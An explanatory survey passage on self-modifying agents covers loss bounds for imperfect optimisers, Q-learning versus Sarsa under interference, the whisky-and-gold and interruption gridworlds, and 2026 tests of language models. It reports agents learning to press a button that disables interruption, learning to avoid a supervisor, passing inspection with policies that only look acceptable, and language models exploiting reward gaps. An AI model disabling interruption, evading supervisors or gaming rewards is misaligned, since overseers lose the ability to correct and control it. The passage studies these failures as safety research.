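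An agent with limited time to think can't be expected to meet this standard, so Demski and colleagues turn to logical induction, which doesn't yet give them what they need. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has hardly begun to calculate. The agent also has to consider every state of belief it might later be in. But on any given day the inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a full description of its later beliefs would be longer than any of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that solves the problem of length by treating the results of further thinking as observations. Earlier work by Demski and Martín Soto produced an updateless agent based on logical induction, but Demski and colleagues call it "not a very good one", and it led to no theorem about self-trust.

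A variant of counterfactual mugging shows how an agent should treat its poor early beliefs. A predictor will toss a biased coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100 if you would have paid after heads. You don't know the bias, but you can watch some practice tosses. If the predictor considers what you would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and always pay.

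An updateless agent thus learns from evidence normally unless something in the world depends on what it would have done with different evidence. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations similarly, so that it isn't stuck with what it believed before it started thinking. They conjecture that this would be possible if the inductor's beliefs met a few more consistency conditions, such as that its expectation for the sum of two quantities equals the sum of its expectations for each. They think this could lead to more realistic theorems about self-trust, though they expect even those to be "woefully unrealistic".

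## Imperfect optimisers and learned Q-values

A perfect optimiser with the realistic value function can rewrite itself repeatedly without losing utility, as measured by its own utility function. Real agents choose imperfectly, hold some wrong beliefs, and may have a utility function slightly different from the one their designers wanted. Tětek and colleagues calculate how much utility an agent can lose when each of these errors is small.

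### Four small errors

The agent acts on its own κ = (u, ρ, γ), but Tětek and colleagues measure its losses by the correct version, κ* = (u*, ρ*, γ*). They consider four agents, each with one fault:

- An imperfect optimiser has the correct κ, but the action it picks at the start may have a Q-value up to ε below the best one.
- A misaligned agent has a utility function that differs from u* by up to ε on any history.
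- An ignorant agent has a belief that, for any set of possible next percepts, gives a probability up to ε away from the correct one.
- An impatient agent has a discount factor below γ*.

Apart from the imperfect optimiser, they all optimise perfectly by their own κ.

Utility is between 0 and 1 on each step, so with γ = 0.99 an agent can lose at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The table gives the bound on each agent's loss from step t onward, and the value of that bound for an error of 0.01.

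| What is slightly wrong | Upper bound on the loss | With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 100 after about 917 steps |
| Utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 |
| Belief | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 |
| Discount factor | about (2γ*^h − 1)/(1 − γ*) | 41.7, if γ* is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.98 |

In the last row, h is the number of steps it takes for the agent's own discount weights to fall by half. (The approximation printed in the paper seems to lack a minus sign, so this version follows the exact bound instead.)

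### Why only the optimiser's loss grows

Suppose the imperfect optimiser can install a successor that will act perfectly for the first 917 steps and then earn nothing for ever. At step 918 this successor will lose 100, everything it could still have earned. Discounted to step 1, when the agent makes the choice, that loss is 100 × 0.99^917, or just under 0.01. The agent may install this successor because doing so is within 0.01 of the best action.

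A loss of δ at step t counts as a loss of γ^(t−1)δ at step 1. The agent can overlook a loss of up to ε at step 1, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this limit doubles about every 69 steps. It is 0.027 at step 100, about 1.5 at step 500, and 100 at around step 917.

An imperfect optimiser that can't modify itself doesn't have this problem. It chooses afresh at every step, and if each choice is within 0.01 of the best available at the time, it never loses more than 0.01 from that step onward. At step 918, earning nothing would lose it 100, far more than this limit allows. If the agent has modified itself, its successor makes this later choice, and nothing requires the successor to be within 0.01 of the best.

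The loss can grow faster if the agent discounts more heavily. With γ = 0.9, the agent can lose at most 10, but the bound reaches that maximum after only about 66 steps.

The bound also applies only to the average loss over possible histories, so the loss on a particular history can be much larger. Suppose a certain percept has probability 0.0001 at the first step, and the agent installs a successor that will ruin everything if that percept appears. If it does appear, the loss would be 99, judged from the first step, but the expected loss is only 0.0099, so the agent could overlook this too.

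Whether this deterioration matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care about step 918 only a ten-thousandth as much as step 1, the agent has lost less than 0.01 by their own standard. But they may have chosen the discount factor for convenience, because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and still want the agent to work well next year. Tětek and colleagues think the second case is more likely, and that self-modification is then a serious problem.

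The other three agents don't deteriorate in this way. Each optimises perfectly with respect to its own κ, so it won't install a successor that does worse by that κ. Its mistakes at step 918 come from the same errors in κ as its mistakes at step 1, and the same bound applies to both.

### Losses that stay constant can still be large

An error in the utility function causes the smallest loss in this example. If u is never wrong by more than 0.01, the agent's estimate of any policy's value is wrong by at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. The agent may overestimate a bad policy by 1 and underestimate the best policy by 1, so it can choose a policy whose value is up to 2 below the best.

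Suppose one action has a correct utility of 1 per step and another has 0.98, but the agent's utility function assigns 0.99 to both. The agent is indifferent between them, so it may choose the worse action every time and lose 0.02 × 100 = 2.

Errors in belief can do far more damage because their effects compound. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step until something fails, then nothing. One action is safe, and the other causes a failure with probability 0.02 each time. If the agent believes that both have a failure probability of 0.01, it is again indifferent and may always take the risky action. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure is then 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, and its expected loss is about 57 of the possible 100.

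The bound of 99.5 is somewhat pessimistic, since Tětek and colleagues prove only that it is within a factor of 2 of the true worst case. But even a loss of 66 is very large for an error of one percentage point. The error would have to be about 0.0001 to bring the bound for beliefs down to 2. These figures apply to a belief that is slightly wrong throughout, not to one that a fault changes partway through.

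Suppose an agent uses a discount factor of γ = 0.98 when the correct factor is 0.99. It can earn 1 on each of the first 35 steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing on those steps and 1 on every later step. It values these options at 25.3 and 24.7, so it takes the early rewards. With the correct factor, the options are worth 29.7 and 70.3, so the agent loses about 40.7, close to the bound of 41.7.

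These bounds allow for errors in the worst direction. Tětek and colleagues also consider random errors, where each utility or probability is equally likely to be too high or too low. In their examples, random errors of 0.01 still cause an average loss of 0.5 for errors in utilities and about 11 for errors in beliefs.

If an agent has all four faults, its loss is at most the sum of the four bounds. Designers can sometimes lower this sum by giving the agent an incorrect discount factor. A smaller factor limits the harm from wrong beliefs, but it adds a discounting error and makes the optimiser's loss grow faster.

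Tětek and colleagues study worst cases because they want to know what designers can guarantee, and they don't claim that real agents will do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody can correct it. In a more realistic model, large errors might be rarer than small ones, but the researchers suspect that losses would grow in a similar way.

The bounds also assume modification independence for the correct belief and for the agent's own belief and utility function. They therefore don't cover cases like the chess server that paid more to programs with a certified utility function.

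Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent could protect itself by knowing that it is an imperfect optimiser. Such an agent could refuse to modify itself unless the expected benefit was larger than its usual error, but its reasoning about its own errors may also be wrong by up to ε.

### What Q-learning and Sarsa assume

These agents calculate Q-values from an explicit belief and utility function. Many practical agents instead learn Q-values from experience, and the learning rule determines which later behaviour those values are based on.

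The two standard rules differ in a single term. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then updates its estimate for a:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves at each update. Q-learning uses the highest estimate for any action in s′, while Sarsa uses the estimate for a′, the action the agent actually takes there.

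Suppose an agent learns the letter game over many rounds, with the original payoffs as its rewards and no discounting. In nine rounds out of ten, the program runs and the agent sends B as its second letter. In the other rounds, it sends whichever second letter is best by the original payoffs. Suppose it has already learned that AA has a payoff of 10 and AB has a payoff of −1, its estimate for opening with A is 0, and α is 0.1. It opens with A, and the program then makes it send B. Q-learning raises the estimate for opening with A to 0.1 × 10 = 1, while Sarsa lowers it to 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1.

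After many rounds, Q-learning's estimate for opening with A approaches 10, because the agent has occasionally seen AA and the rule calculates the estimate as if the agent always followed A with the best letter. Sarsa's estimate settles around 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1. Under both rules, the estimate for opening with B is 1. The Q-learner therefore opens with A and gets 0.1 on average, while the Sarsa agent opens with B and gets 1.

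Neither rule contains an explicit belief or utility function. The states that actually follow each action take the place of ρ, and the rewards the agent receives take the place of u. The example therefore works only if the agent still receives the original payoffs. If the program also changed the rewards, both agents would learn from the new ones.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this difference in general. Its model adds a rule that gives the probability that the agent carries out each action, given its state and the policy it is trying to follow. This rule can represent random exploration, a damaged motor or a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions.

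The equation behind Q-learning provably has the same solution whatever rule determines how the agent's actions are interfered with. A Q-learner therefore learns the policy that would be best if nothing interfered with its actions. The equation behind Sarsa gives the true value of what the agent will do, including the effects of interference.

Whether an algorithm ignores interference depends on whether it updates with the action its policy proposes or the one the agent carries out. Langlois and Everitt show that the common explanation, that Sarsa learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy") while Q-learning can learn about a different one ("off-policy"), doesn't predict this. They describe a version of Sarsa that updates with the next action its policy proposes, even if something else overrides that action. This version is also on-policy, but it reaches the same solution as Q-learning.

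Because a Q-learner ignores interference, it has no reason to hide from a supervisor who overrides it, but it also has no reason to avoid an accident that would damage its motors. Sarsa can learn to avoid both the supervisor and the accident.

If a supervisor inspects the agent's policy before letting it act, a method that tries out whole policies and keeps the ones with the most total reward may find a policy that only looks acceptable.

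Sarsa's equations may have no solution when the interference depends on the policy, because the policy must be the best one according to values that change with it. The same can happen with the chore that each self wants to leave to the next.

### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested both rules in a small grid where an agent can damage its own later behaviour. The agent loses 1 for every step and gets 50 for reaching a gold coin. The game ends when it reaches the coin or after 100 steps. On the way, it can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5, but afterwards 90% of its actions are random. The agent can see whether it has drunk the whisky.

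According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), walking around the flask takes six steps and scores 50 − 6 = 44. Going straight through it takes four steps, so an agent that drank the whisky and stayed in full control would score 50 + 5 − 4 = 51.

These are the two values that Q-learning compares, apart from the mild discounting used in training. Its update takes the maximum over next actions, so it values drinking as if the agent would then walk straight to the gold. Letting the agent observe that it is drunk doesn't help, just as adding the acting pair to the state didn't help Q* in the letter game. Sarsa's estimate for drinking is much lower because it includes the random steps that follow.

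Leike and colleagues used Rainbow, a program that learns Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. They trained one version with the Q-learning update and another with the Sarsa update, for a million steps per run. Before it drank the whisky, the agent chose a random action one time in five, which gave it many chances to find both routes. The Q-learning version learned to drink the whisky and scored worse than the Sarsa version, which learned to walk around it.

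This result required turning off one of Rainbow's usual features, which adds up the actual rewards from several steps before applying the maximum. When the feature used three steps, the Q-learning agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those rewards already showed the effects of its random moves. A practical Q-learner may therefore not ignore changes to its later behaviour as completely as the formula suggests.

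The tendency that makes Q-learning drink the whisky helped in another of their grids, where a tile on the way to the goal had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the game. A button some way off the path disabled this interruption, but the designers wanted the agent to leave the button alone. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press it, while Rainbow with Q-learning ignored the interruptions.

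This result depended on Rainbow recording the action the grid executed rather than the one the agent chose. While the agent was interrupted, the grid replaced its chosen action, such as "left", with "up". If Rainbow had recorded "left", it would have learned that moving left from that tile sometimes has no effect.

The same change could reverse the whisky result. If the program recorded the moves the agent tried to make, Q-learning would treat the drunken stumbling as a property of the world, like a slippery floor. The agent would then learn that even the best plan works badly after drinking, and would avoid the flask. So with the same update rule, an agent's response to its own impairment depends on whether the program records the randomness as part of the agent or part of the environment.

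### Recent tests with language models

In 2026, Gallego revisited whisky and gold with two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had to list all their moves in advance. The instructions called the whisky an "item" worth 5 and didn't mention its effect.

With fixed instructions, both models took the item and typically scored about 1, even when asked to reason step by step. In another version, each model reviewed the rewards from three attempts and wrote advice for the next round. After one review, both learned to avoid the item, and their median score was 44.

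Reward alone was enough here because being drunk lowers the reward. In some of the other grids, the reward didn't reflect everything the designers wanted, and reviewing the reward led the models to exploit the difference.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text picture of each grid and a list of possible moves, but no explanation of the rewards. The models chose one move at a time and could see their last four steps. Their average scores on the whisky and gold grid ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, and Çağatan and Zhao call this grid "near-solved".

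However, the score doesn't show that the models avoided the whisky. If the layout and rewards matched Gallego's, a model that walked around the flask could score at most 44, so GPT-5-mini, which averaged 47.9, probably drank in some games. A good score can also come from a misunderstanding. In the grid with the interruption tile, one model did well on the designers' measure because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

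Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but not on whisky and gold. Both of these studies show that a capable model can fail in the same way as the Q-learner when it plans without knowing how an action will affect its later behaviour. Neither compares Q-learning with Sarsa, so they don't replace the 2017 experiment.

### Learning is not always self-modification

Everitt and colleagues don't count a Q-learner's learning as self-modification, because the Q-learner follows a single policy on histories. The bound for imperfect optimisers can grow only when an agent hands its later choices to a successor that need not meet the same standard, so it doesn't imply that a Q-learner will get exponentially worse just because its table changes. An ordinary Q-learner may still do badly for other reasons, such as poor early estimates.

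Whisky and gold is harder to classify. Drinking changes a setting in the agent's program, much as the Mars rover damaged its computer by running into a rock. But you could also describe the agent as following one fixed policy, under which it usually moves at random after drinking.

The agents in the grid also have to drink to learn what the change does, unlike Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. The harm from drinking is limited because the game restarts after at most 100 steps.
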